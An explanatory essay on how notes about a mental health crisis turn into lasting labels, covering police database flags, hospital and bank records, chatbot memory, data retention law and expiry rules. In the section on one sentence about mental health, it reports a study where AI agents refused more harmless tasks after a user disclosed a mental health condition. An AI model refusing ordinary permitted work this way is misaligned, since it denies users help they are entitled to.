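A note about a crisis can become a label when other organisations copy it, when somebody uses it for a new purpose or when it changes what staff expect of the person. Fear of being recorded can also do harm, because it keeps people quiet. The evidence for these effects is uneven. The Canadian records certainly stopped people from travelling, but most of the worry about what chatbots remember rests on examples and a few experiments.

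### Turned back at the border

In late November 2013, Ellen Richardson, a paraplegic woman from Toronto, went to the city's airport on her way to a cruise. US border officers told her she could not enter the United States without medical clearance because of a mental health episode in 2012. She had attempted suicide that year while depressed, and Toronto police had answered the emergency call. She offered to let the officers speak to her psychiatrist, but they refused, and she missed the cruise.

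Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, investigated, and *Crossing the Line* (2014), her report, describes Richardson's case and three others. In 2010, border officers stopped Lois Kamenitz on her way to visit family in California because of a suicide attempt four years earlier. She flew four days later, after an approved doctor had cleared her. In 2013, another woman told an officer that she had had suicidal thoughts that spring because of stress over housing, but now felt stable. She could not board her flight either. The fourth case involved a lawyer whom officers questioned in 2012. He said that the police had come to his home after an accident. He became afraid to cross the border for work in case officers turned him back in front of clients.

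The information reached the border through a shared police database. Toronto's police had a policy of entering every confirmed suicide attempt in the Canadian Police Information Centre (CPIC), which police across the country use. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which runs CPIC, had given the FBI access in exchange for access to the American equivalent. The FBI then extended its access to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border service. US immigration law allows officers to refuse entry to people who have a mental disorder and whose behaviour has threatened their own safety or anyone else's.

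Each step had a reason, but together they copied a record of a medical emergency into a system used by about 300 agencies. Toronto's officers had written the entries to help colleagues who might meet the same person again, and border officers then used them to decide whether to let people cross the border for a holiday.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Disclosure of information about complainant's attempted suicide* (2017) examines a complaint from a woman turned back in November 2013. She had changed her mind during a suicide attempt in June 2012 and called for help herself, and had since had treatment and no further crisis. But the Canadian Police Information Centre (CPIC) database still held a "Caution" flag that read "Suicidal Tendencies", so the police had recorded one event as a lasting trait.

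That flag had no automatic expiry date. A separate entry about the attempt was due to expire after five years because the police had also marked it "Mental Health". Without that mark, it would have expired after two years. Police could renew either kind of entry.

American users of Canada's CPIC database could see the suicide entries, including those about people who had called an ambulance, but not acquittals, withdrawn charges or pardoned convictions. A traveller who wanted clearance had to see one of three approved doctors in Toronto and pay hundreds of dollars. Her clearance could expire long before the flag did, so she would probably need another examination if she travelled again more than a year later.

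These refusals, missed trips and medical bills are documented harms, but their scale is unknown. Cavoukian told VICE that no one knew exactly how many people were in the database for such reasons. She worried most that people might hesitate to call for help if they knew what could follow. This is plausible, but the investigation did not measure whether it happened.

### The remedy and the police's objection

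Cavoukian recommended that Ontario's police enter a suicide attempt in the shared database only if the person had seriously threatened or harmed others during the attempt, seemed to be trying to provoke the police into killing them, had a history of serious violence, or was in police custody at the time. She also recommended that police forces remove old entries that met none of these conditions and give people a clear way to ask for removal.

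The RCMP called the test "fundamentally flawed and dangerous". It argued that officers answering a call often need to know about an earlier suicide attempt, for the person's safety as well as their own. Toronto's police added that people with past attempts are probably at higher risk of suicide, and that CPIC was the only quick way to warn other forces. Cavoukian replied that police often never learn what happened after they took someone to hospital, and that an earlier attempt does not show a person's current state of mind.

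The police had a point, since a past attempt does signal higher risk. That is a reason to tell an officer who is on the way to someone's home, but not a border officer who is checking a passport. Cavoukian also left the police free to keep the information in their local records, where it could still help officers in the same city.

Most of the police forces Cavoukian consulted soon stopped entering suicide attempts automatically, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Commissioner launches legal action to halt the indiscriminate disclosure* (2014). Toronto's did not, and in June 2014 Cavoukian took it to court. The commissioner's office dropped the case two years later. Nanaimo News Now's *Privacy watchdog drops case against Toronto police over attempted suicide info* (2016) reports that the Toronto police had agreed to restrict what American border officers could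 see, put a time limit on sharing within Canada and let people apply for early removal. Global News reported that Ontario also moved to keep suicide attempts out of the background checks that employers request.

In 2017 the federal privacy commissioner upheld the complaint against the RCMP. The RCMP had changed the system by then, but the commissioner found the new rules unclear and warned that information about people who had attempted suicide could still be disclosed to US border officials.

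Toronto's current rules cover more cases than Cavoukian's test. The Toronto Police Service's *Attempt/Threaten Suicide Information on CPIC* lists her four circumstances and adds a fifth, in which the police have detained the person under the Mental Health Act and a doctor has ordered a psychiatric assessment. If the widow lived in Toronto and the police took her to hospital on the night she left letters for her family, she could be entered in the national database without having threatened anyone. American users should not see that entry, because the Toronto Police Services Board's *Placement of Attempted or Threatened Suicide Information* (2016) limits them to entries that meet one of four criteria. She could apply for removal at any time, but the three people who decide all work in the police records department.

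### Warnings in hospital records

Hospitals use *behavioural flags* to warn staff that a patient has been threatening or disruptive. The flags are meant to prevent violence, which emergency staff often face. They do not record a mental health crisis as such, but a frightened or newly bereaved person who shouts at a nurse once may still be flagged at later visits.

*Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) covers about 195,600 patients who visited three emergency departments in Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019. Only 683 had a flag. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 among Black patients and 2.4 among White patients, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as age, sex and hospital. The researchers analysed frequent visitors separately because these patients tend to have more complex behavioural health needs.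 Of the 881 patients who averaged more than six visits a year, 157 had a flag, or more than one in six.

Staff ordered fewer laboratory tests, scans and medicines during visits by flagged patients, who were also more likely to leave before seeing a clinician or against medical advice. These differences do not prove that the flags worsened care. About 10% of flagged visits received the least urgent triage grade, compared with 3% of other visits, so some flagged patients may have needed fewer tests. Patients who have argued with staff before may also be more likely to leave early, even without a flag.

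An experiment gives firmer evidence that a note can change what staff expect and do. In 2018 Anna Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same imaginary patient, a man with sickle cell disease who was in severe pain. The notes contained the same medical facts, but one was neutral and the other used wording that cast doubt on him. Those who read the second note thought worse of the patient and chose less intensive pain treatment, so the wording must have made the difference.

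Research on children suggests that bias can affect whom staff flag. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, from one children's emergency department, found that staff flagged Black youths as a high aggression risk more often than White youths, even when their answers to a screening questionnaire were similar. Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, found more flags for Black children, particularly those under eight, across 55,865 hospital encounters. They suggest that staff may be reacting to the families as well as the patients.

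None of these studies followed people flagged for grief or suicidal distress, but they are still a warning for a bank that lets any employee type "aggressive" or "unstable" into a customer's file after one bad phone call. Staff who read the file later will see that employee's judgement without having heard the call.

### Keeping quiet at the bank

The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has found in surveys that most people with mental health problems have not told their bank about them. Some do not realise the bank could help, and others fear it will treat them differently or refuse them credit. The FCA recognises this reluctance in its 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, and expects firms to make disclosure easier and to explain how they will use what a customer tells them.

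This silence does harm even if the fear is mistaken. A widow who worries that the bank will think she can't manage a mortgage may not mention that she cannot take in what its letters say. The bank will then keep sending them, and may think she is careless when she doesn't reply.

The surveys show what people fear, but not whether banks refuse loans because of notes about mental health, or how many people would speak up if the bank promised to delete the note. An expiry date on the note won't persuade someone who thinks telling the bank is pointless, but an offer of specific help might. The bank could ask whether she would prefer a phone call to a letter, without asking why, and she would have less to fear from answering.

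### Crisis conversations as a business asset

People may be more willing to confide in a service that exists to help them, but the service may later find another use for what they said. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, lets people in distress text with trained volunteers. In 2018 it set up Loris, a company that sold customer service software, and held a stake in it. It shared anonymised data from crisis conversations with Loris, which used what it learned to help companies handle difficult customers.

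Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing data from users' messages with Loris. Crisis Text Line at first defended this, pointing out that it had removed identifying details and that users had agreed to its terms. Within days it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had. No one is known to have been identified from the data, so the documented wrong is that it was used for a new purpose. Someone texting for help in a crisis is in no position to study the terms, and few would expect their messages to be used to improve how a company handles complaints. The news may have made some people less willing to text, though it is hard to know how many.

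Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and could then sell its archive of named users' conversations to pay its debts. The company stores every exchange between its users and its invented characters, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

The chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be part of an auction, and the only bidder disclosed beforehand was a company set up the day before it was selected. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and wanted the court to change the terms of the auction to protect users' privacy. They also argued that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

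In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This would protect children, but not an adult who had told a character about wanting to die, even though her chats could be just as sensitive.

There is no evidence so far that the buyer has misused anything. It may keep the same privacy rules and just run the app. But a provider that stores crisis conversations indefinitely cannot be sure who will control them after a bankruptcy, whatever it has promised. The conversations could not have been auctioned if the provider had deleted them when they were no longer useful to the user.

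### What chatbots remember

ChatGPT's memory also saves short notes about users and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from the accounts of 80 volunteers, most of them in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request, and 35% of the volunteers had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked.

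The researchers classed 52% of the notes as psychological. One recorded that the user feared failure, especially in career decisions. But the category covered goals and plans as well as emotions, so it would include a note that someone wants to learn Spanish. Most of the notes (84%) closely reflected what the user had written. The greater risk for the widow is therefore that ChatGPT would keep something that had stopped being true, rather than invent something about her.

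Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for this problem in 7,051 notes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that the memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, citing examples such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They did not measure how often this happened. They found health information in 41% of the notes, but most of it was only age, sex or occupation. Only about 2% of all the notes concerned stigmatised matters such as mental health, reproductive health or addiction, though even one such note could stay attached to a user for years.

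Both studies cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since introduced a version that builds an up-to-date picture of the user in the background, drawing on many conversations. The new version might correct outdated notes sooner, or it might combine scattered remarks into a more revealing profile.

A stored note can also lead a chatbot to record the same information again. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested AI agents with memory and found that more than a third of their replies repeated a personal detail from an earlier session. Few of these details were wrong, and users tended to confirm them, so the details went into the new session's summary too. If the widow's chatbot opens a conversation in the spring by asking how she is coping with her loss, she will probably answer, though she may have wanted to talk about tomatoes, and the chatbot will record grief again.

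*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI memory, calls the more serious error "historical label fixation", which means treating an early, tentative impression as a stable diagnosis even when the user's symptoms have changed. The tests also cover the opposite failure, in which a chatbot remembers having reassured someone and so plays down signs that they are getting worse. An old note that the widow "is grieving but not suicidal" could be more dangerous than one that overstates her risk.

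### One sentence about mental health

A memory becomes a label if it changes how a chatbot handles unrelated requests. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this by giving AI agents 176 harmless tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task. In the second, it began with a description of the user, who worked as a project coordinator and liked reading and films. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that description.

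The table shows how often three models refused the harmless tasks.

| Model | Task only | With ordinary description | With mental health sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the added sentence led to about 14 more refusals out of 176. The ordinary description had already added about 18. Much of the increase therefore came from telling the model anything personal at all. The average task score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also fell after the disclosure, from 55.7% to 51.9%. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

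These results are suggestive, not conclusive. The effect of the extra sentence was usually modest and not reliably significant once Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. The tasks were harmless versions of ones designed to test misuse, so they probably looked more suspicious than everyday requests. The sentence also appeared in the prompt, whereas a real memory system might not include it for an unrelated task. Newer models may also behave differently.

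Yildirim does not claim that stigma caused the refusals. The models may have treated the sentence as a sign that the user needed more protection. Either way, the user would get less help with an ordinary task without knowing that a remark from a bad night was the reason. A provider could check for this by running the same everyday requests with and without the stored note.

### When a record helps

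Deleting everything is the opposite mistake. Without a note on her account, the widow may have to tell her bank again that her husband has died each time she reaches someone new. Britain's Tell Us Once service lets a bereaved person report a death to most government departments at once. It copies information about a death into many systems, as CPIC copied information about suicide attempts, but the bereaved person asks for this and knows what it is for.

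Chatbot memory has similar advantages. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which a chatbot's accumulated context could support useful health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits for care. In tests reported in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, agents without memory made more unfounded assumptions about the user. A chatbot that had forgotten the funeral might suggest that the widow ask her husband for help with the pension forms.

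A missing record can sometimes lead to a death. When police transfer a suicidal prisoner, the staff who receive him need to know about the risk that night. Toronto's police told Cavoukian that several coroners' inquests had recognised how important such information can be in preventing deaths in custody, and her test kept an exception for suicide attempts made in custody. Elsewhere, a clinician who does not know that a patient left hospital last week after an attempt may not ask the right question. A flag that staff must regularly review, such as the one the US veterans' health service uses for patients at high risk of suicide, can provide that warning without becoming permanent.

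## Recording an episode and letting the record lapse

A note about the widow's crisis is more likely to help her, and less likely to become a label, if the company makes good decisions about whether to write anything down, what to write, who can read it, when it ends, who can renew it, and how she can see and correct it. Staff often write such notes in a minute or two during a phone call, so the company has to make most of these decisions in advance.

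### Whether to write anything down

Many episodes need no record. When the widow explains that she is only stuck on a pension form, the chatbot can help with the form and keep nothing about her mood. A record is worth making if somebody will have to treat her differently later and explaining herself again would burden her.

In *The important challenge of transient vulnerable customers*, Harle (2020), who worked for the British wealth manager Quilter, considered whether financial firms should record only vulnerabilities that will last. Harle saw two difficulties. It is often hard to tell whether a vulnerability will last. And while a financial adviser who has known a customer for years can remember a temporary one, a large provider has several teams, so the customer may reach somebody who knows nothing about last week's call.

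Whether the bank records the widow's situation should probably depend on whether it affects how the bank serves her, not on how long it lasts. Needing help for three weeks can justify a three-week note, but even a lasting condition doesn't justify one if it makes no difference to how the bank serves her.

A company could also keep only a safety signal and discard the conversation behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes such a system, which OpenAI began testing with business customers in August 2026. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text. Anthropic instead requires business customers who want its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention, because it believes it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests.

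Both policies concern threats such as hacking, and OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts. But a crisis record involves the same choice. An alert stored without the text that triggered it reveals less if it leaks, though a reviewer who later finds only "self-harm alert, 14 March" cannot tell whether it came from a suicidal message or a novelist's draft.

### Write the need, not the cause

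A *support need* is what a person needs done differently, recorded without the reason or diagnosis behind it. The bank could describe the widow's difficulties as a support need or by their cause.

| Cause | Support need | How staff can tell it is over |
|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerable, bereaved" | Ring her before sending forms | She says letters are fine again |
| "Not sleeping, anxious" | Call after 11 a.m. | She asks for a different time |
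| "Can't cope with money" | Go through the mortgage statement with her | She has managed two on her own |

Unlike the single word "bereaved", each entry in the middle column tells a clerk what to do and when to stop.

Britain's energy companies have mixed the two approaches. They keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, such as advance notice of power cuts. *Refining the Needs Codes*, a set of industry slides from 2017, lists codes for needs, such as "Medicine refrigeration" and "Additional presence preferred", alongside "Mental health", which does not describe a need. An engineer who sees "Mental health" before knocking on a door learns something private about the customer without learning how to help.

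Ofgem's *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2026), a progress report from the energy regulator, describes a tool at the supplier E.ON that prompts staff to ask how a customer's circumstances affect her daily needs and to record the answer with her consent. Such a record is more useful than a code, but it is also more detailed and could do more harm if the wrong people saw it.

Some needs reveal their cause, as "Don't ask to speak to her husband" does. Stating only the need is also not enough when somebody's life may be in danger. It would be dangerous to tell a nurse only "Be patient with him" if he attempted suicide last week.

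### What data protection law requires

A joint statement by the FCA and ICO (March 2026) explains how the law applies when British financial firms record a customer's vulnerability. It stresses that data protection law does not stop firms from helping such customers, although the law does limit what information they can keep.

| Principle | What it requires | Effect on the widow's note |
|---|---|---|
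| Purpose limitation | Tell her why the firm is using the information | A note made to help her is not a sales lead for life insurance |
| Data minimisation | Keep the least information that does the job | Her preference for phone calls, not the story of the funeral |
| Accuracy | Keep facts correct, up to date and not misleading | "Vulnerable" may mislead in four years, though her husband is still dead |
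| Storage limitation | Keep nothing longer than necessary | The note goes when she no longer needs the help |

The statement does not specify how many months firms should keep notes. Each firm has to choose a period and be able to defend it, so a cautious firm could keep notes too long and justify this as prudence.

Health data needs extra protection. Besides an ordinary legal ground for using it, the firm must meet a second condition, such as the customer's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The Data Protection Act 2018 lists 23 specific conditions for substantial public interest. One covers protecting the economic well-being of people at risk, but only if the risk comes from injury, illness or disability, so it does not cover ordinary grief. A note that the widow's husband died is not in itself health data about her, but a note that she has been "depressed since his death"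 is. Recording only the support need will often avoid the problem, though a need that reveals an illness can still count as health data.

Consent gives a person the most control because she can withdraw it. But someone in an acute crisis may be unable to give it, and others never answer the letter asking for it. Energy UK, the suppliers' trade body, reports in its *PSR Consultation Response* (2024) that energy suppliers originally relied on explicit consent to put customers on the register, and that by 2024 some had begun switching to substantial public interest as their ground for sharing the data. The change may protect more people during a power cut, but it weakens a customer's ability to take herself off the register.

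Other rules apply when software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a customer. The firm must tell her about the decision, give her a simple way to challenge it and have a person review it, and check regularly that the system works. If the decision uses health data, the firm also needs her explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a basis in law. Moving the widow up a telephone queue would probably not trigger these rules, but refusing her an overdraft would.

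The FCA and ICO mention a firm that calculated a vulnerability score from transactions and chats, then adjusted the support it offered. A customer can tell the firm that she no longer needs phone calls, but she can't easily correct a score of 70 that should be 40.

They also describe a lender that made better use of its records. It compared its credit rejections with the support needs that applicants had mentioned, and found that its software was turning down many people with mobility needs. The cause was a rule that automatically declined such applicants if their main income was benefits. The lender could discover this without knowing anybody's diagnosis.

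### Who can read it, renew it and correct it

Only the people who have to act on a note should be able to read it. At the widow's bank, these are her named contact and the teams dealing with the joint account and the mortgage. The marketing department and the staff who decide on loans could not use the note to help her.

Wider access can sometimes spare people distress. Ofgem reports that the energy supplier Octopus stores what a customer says about her circumstances in one place, so that she has to explain them only once. British banks and building societies also share a service for reporting a death to several of them at once. Each bank would have to know that fact anyway. But if a bank told the others how badly a widow was coping, it would be passing on an opinion that might be wrong by the time they read it.

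Whoever renews a note should have spoken to the customer since the last entry and should write down a new reason. The old note cannot count as evidence for renewing it, because a mistaken entry could then be renewed indefinitely. Likewise, software should not extend a chatbot's crisis note just because the widow mentions her husband again, since she may do so for the rest of her life.

British law lets people ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, and a company normally has a month to respond. Few people who have just lost a husband will think of sending a formal request. It is easier for staff to read the note to the customer as they write it: "I'm putting down that we'll ring you before sending forms, and that we'll check with you in the spring. Is that right?" This takes ten seconds, lets the customer correct mistakes and tells her when the note will end.

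Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT rarely notified users when its memory system stored something about their health. To remove it, users had to look through a settings menu and delete entries one by one, or turn memory off. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which presents a chatbot memory that ties each fact to a time and an emotion, warns that inferred emotional states are ambiguous and may persist after they are out of date. The paper recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system remembers, and control how long it keeps it. Dating each entry also helps, since "very low, 3 November" is less likely to mislead in June than "very low" alone.

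### Copies that outlive the original

An expiry date achieves little if another company has a copy without one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When people come out of insolvency, a German court can discharge their remaining debts. The public insolvency register deletes its record of the discharge after six months, but SCHUFA kept its own copy for three years, as the industry's code of conduct allowed. Two people asked the data protection authority in the state of Hesse to order SCHUFA to delete their entries. The authority refused, and they went to court.

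The CJEU's summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says that a private agency may not keep data about a discharge for longer than the public register does, and must delete it as soon as possible after that. A discharge is supposed to let someone return to economic life, which is hard if lenders still count it against them. The full ruling, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), adds that longer storage does more harm to the person's interests and private life and so needs a stronger justification, and that holding the same data in several places is in itself a more serious intrusion.

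In a related ruling that day, the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily when deciding whether to lend. The rules on automated decisions can therefore cover a score calculated by one company even when another company refuses the loan.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since limited the effect of the ruling on storage, deciding on 18 December 2025 that the CJEU's reasoning does not extend to other data on late payments (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). An appeal court had awarded €500 to someone who had paid three debts up to 21 months late, because SCHUFA had kept the entries after payment (heise online, *Credit data storage*). The Federal Court overturned the award because SCHUFA had received the information directly from the creditors, not from a public register.

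The Federal Court broadly approved rules that generally let agencies keep a record of a settled debt for three years. The period falls to 18 months if there was only one unpaid debt, the agency hears of its payment within 100 days and there are no other bad entries. A person can also argue that special circumstances justify a shorter period.

The shorter period will not help many people who fall behind because of a crisis. A widow who stops opening her post is likely to miss the electricity and phone bills together, and two unpaid debts disqualify her. She could plead special circumstances, though it is unclear whether bereavement would be enough.

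SCHUFA argues that without such data lenders would offer fewer loans at higher interest rates. German courts have also accepted evidence that the risk of another default remains higher for years after a debt is paid. But the discharge ruling shows that the law can require a record to be deleted while it is still useful. Lawmakers can decide that a person's fresh start matters more than what a lender could still learn from the entry. The same argument applies to a note about a suicidal episode, which may still have some predictive value long after using it has stopped being fair. British courts can take the CJEU's 2023 rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

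### What a safety summary keeps

OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* in May 2026 as temporary records for ChatGPT. If a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or a threat to others, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short factual note. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the user to help. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ordinary memory, which personalises the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

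A summary could link the widow's remark on Monday about joining her husband to her practical question on Thursday. It shouldn't affect the answer to a request for a recipe.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of safe replies improved for threats against others as well as for suicide and self-harm.

| Type of danger | Within one long conversation | Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant |
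|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

Only the last column is relevant to the summaries, because a model doesn't need a note to connect messages within one conversation. Even in that column, some of the gain may come from training the model to use context more carefully.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from two thirds of the summaries scoring 4 and the rest 5, in which case the errors are probably small, or from one in six scoring 1 and the rest 5. OpenAI does not give the spread, though the difference matters a great deal to a person whose summary is wrong. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries seldom interfere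 where they aren't needed.

The design follows most of the principles of a good crisis record. The summaries are brief, factual, separate from personalisation and limited to a narrow purpose. But OpenAI gives no retention period beyond "a limited time". In its announcement, it also does not explain whether users can read, correct or delete a summary, or whether deleting a conversation deletes the summary made from it.

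The company does give periods for other data. According to its *Temporary chat FAQ*, OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). There may be a reason not to announce how long a note about threats against others is kept, since someone planning an attack could wait for it to lapse. A person in a suicidal crisis is much less likely to do that, and might speak more freely if they knew the note would disappear in two weeks.

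### When deletion does not happen

A court can forbid a company to delete records that it promised in good faith to delete. This happened in 2025 to OpenAI, which The New York Times and other publishers are suing over copyright. The publishers asked for users' conversations as possible evidence, and the court ordered OpenAI to preserve them.

Lightcap (2025), then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered chats by people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including deleted chats that would normally have disappeared within 30 days. OpenAI appealed the order and moved the data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

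OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, the company said it would still store a limited set of data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep conversations from Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. But if someone in Ohio had written about her grief in May and deleted the chat the next morning, OpenAI might still have it.

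The order shows that a lawsuit, like a bankruptcy, can override a company's plan to delete data. Courts have good reason to stop companies from destroying evidence, and there is no sign that anyone misused the preserved conversations. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. A company can therefore protect people in crisis more reliably by storing less in the first place. It should also admit that a court may delay deletion, and tell users when that happens.

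### A date, an event or a review

Protection can end on a date set at the start, after an event that shows the crisis is over, or when somebody reviews the case and decides to end it. All three methods have been used for years.

| | Fixed date | Event | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Temporary codes on the energy register | Debt pause during mental health crisis treatment | US veterans' high-risk suicide flag |
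| When it ends | On a date chosen at the start | 30 days after crisis treatment ends | When staff decide, with a review at least every 90 days |
| Main advantage | Nobody has to remember it | It follows the person's own recovery | Staff can allow for a setback |
| Main weakness | The date may be wrong | It helps only people whose crisis has a recognised end | It takes staff time and can become a formality |

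The energy register once admitted only customers who were disabled, chronically sick or of pensionable age. Ofgem later opened it to anyone in a vulnerable situation, including a temporary one, according to New Power's *Ofgem opens Priority Services Register to more vulnerable energy customers*. The 2017 slides list three temporary codes, for life changes, recovery after hospital and householders under 18. A supplier can set an end date for these entries. This is easy for a 17-year-old householder, who will turn 18 on a known day, but the supplier has to guess when to end a widow's entry.

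About 32% of household electricity customers were on the register at the end of 2025, up from around 25% five years earlier. Ofgem presents the increase as evidence that suppliers are identifying more people who need help. But the share would also rise if people joined during a crisis and seldom left, and the figures don't separate the two explanations. Charities told Ofgem that registration does not always lead to practical help, and the regulator is now reviewing what the register is for.

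Some companies combine a long-lasting entry with a regular check. In *Sign up for Priority Services*, Wessex Water promises to check in with registered customers every two years, making two attempts to reach them by text, email or post. A two-year interval is reasonable for someone with a lasting disability, but a bereaved customer could have stopped needing the service 18 months before anyone asked.

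The *mental health crisis moratorium* in England and Wales pauses a person's debts during crisis treatment and for 30 days afterwards, however long the treatment lasts. An approved mental health professional must confirm that the person is receiving crisis treatment, in hospital or from a specialist community team, and a debt adviser then arranges the pause. During the pause, creditors cannot add most interest and charges, demand payment or take enforcement action. A person who relapses can have another moratorium.

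Suppose the widow goes into hospital on the night she leaves letters for her family, and a crisis team then treats her at home for three weeks. The pause would last 51 days, without requiring her to predict her recovery or her creditors to judge it. But if she got through the same night with her sister's help and never saw a crisis team, she would not qualify. The rule depends on treatment because an outsider can verify it, so it misses people who can't get treatment.

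Thirty days may also be too short. In the Swedish study of people who died by suicide within three months of leaving a psychiatric ward, half of the deaths came after day 32. Treatment at home by a crisis team would extend the pause, and the measure concerns debts rather than suicide risk. Still, it would be better if creditors did not all start writing again at once.

In the US veterans' health service, a suicide prevention coordinator at each hospital decides whether to put a high-risk flag on a patient's record. Flagged patients get extra appointments and a written safety plan, and staff must review the flag at least every 90 days. Giving one coordinator the decision makes it less likely that a single clinician's warning will stay on file just because nobody feels entitled to remove it.

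In a 2022 study of veterans' records, Hein and colleagues found that patients' risk of suicide was still raised after staff removed the flag. This suggests that staff should reduce care gradually and book a further appointment before they remove the flag. It does not show that staff removed the flags too early, because they flag people whose risk was high for long-standing reasons. The study also cannot show whether losing the extra appointments did any harm.

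Reviews are practical for a bank. If 100,000 of its customers lose someone close each year and each review takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time employees. A chatbot company with millions of alarms a week could not review each one, so its crisis notes have to expire on a fixed date unless something new happens.

### How false flags build up

When flags are permanent, even a low weekly error rate can wrongly mark many people over time. If 1% of users who are never in distress trigger a false alarm each week, and the errors are independent, about 41% of them would be flagged within a year (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41).

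If each flag lasts two weeks, a user has one only if the detector raised a false alarm about them in the past two weeks. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, even though the detector makes the same number of mistakes in both cases.

| How long a flag lasts | Wrongly flagged at any time, 1% weekly false-alarm rate | Same, 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Three months | 12.2% | 1.3% |
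| Six months | 23.0% | 2.6% |
| Permanent, after one year | 40.7% | 5.1% |
| Permanent, after five years | 92.7% | 22.9% |

If flags were permanent, even a detector ten times as accurate would wrongly mark more than a fifth of these users within five years. Replacing permanent flags with two-week flags reduces the number of people marked after a year more than making the detector ten times as accurate does.

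Some people set off the detector far more often than others, so the errors are not independent. Suppose all the false alarms come from a tenth of users, each of whom has a 10% chance of triggering one each week. The overall rate is still 1% a week, but permanent flags would mark about 10% of users within a year instead of 41%.

Two-week flags would mark 1.9% of people at any time, almost the same as before, but each person in the unlucky tenth would have a flag about 19% of the time. A short expiry helps these people less than it helps everyone else. They also need their corrections to last beyond one conversation, so that someone who has explained that she writes crime novels doesn't have to explain it again next week.

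### Ending too early

All these figures measure only the harm of keeping a flag. A company that deletes a flag too soon may treat a person's second suicidal peak as if it were the first.

The loss is smaller for a chatbot than it first appears, because it can still recognise distress after the note has gone. If the widow writes again that she intends to die, she should get the same response with or without a record. The chatbot does lose a reason to take extra care with ambiguous messages. A bank has no similar way to detect distress, so once its note lapses, it starts sending the widow long letters again and she has to ask for help a second time. A bank should therefore be slower than a chatbot provider to end a note, especially as the bank's note records only that she prefers the telephone.

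Remembering a crisis does not guarantee good support afterwards. *Remembering Is Not Enough* tested this with 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 volunteers. One model played the user and another an assistant with memory. Each simulation ran for 60 sessions, and in two of the three versions the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one of these versions, but came back to it in the other, where they might recover, stall or feel hopeful and hopeless at once.

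After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in the same stretch of a simulation without a crisis, mainly because it recommended next steps too early. This happened most often when recovery had stalled. The assistant rarely gave plainly unhelpful advice, but it often left out things clinicians expected, such as following up or planning what to do next. When the user returned to the crisis, premature advice became less common.

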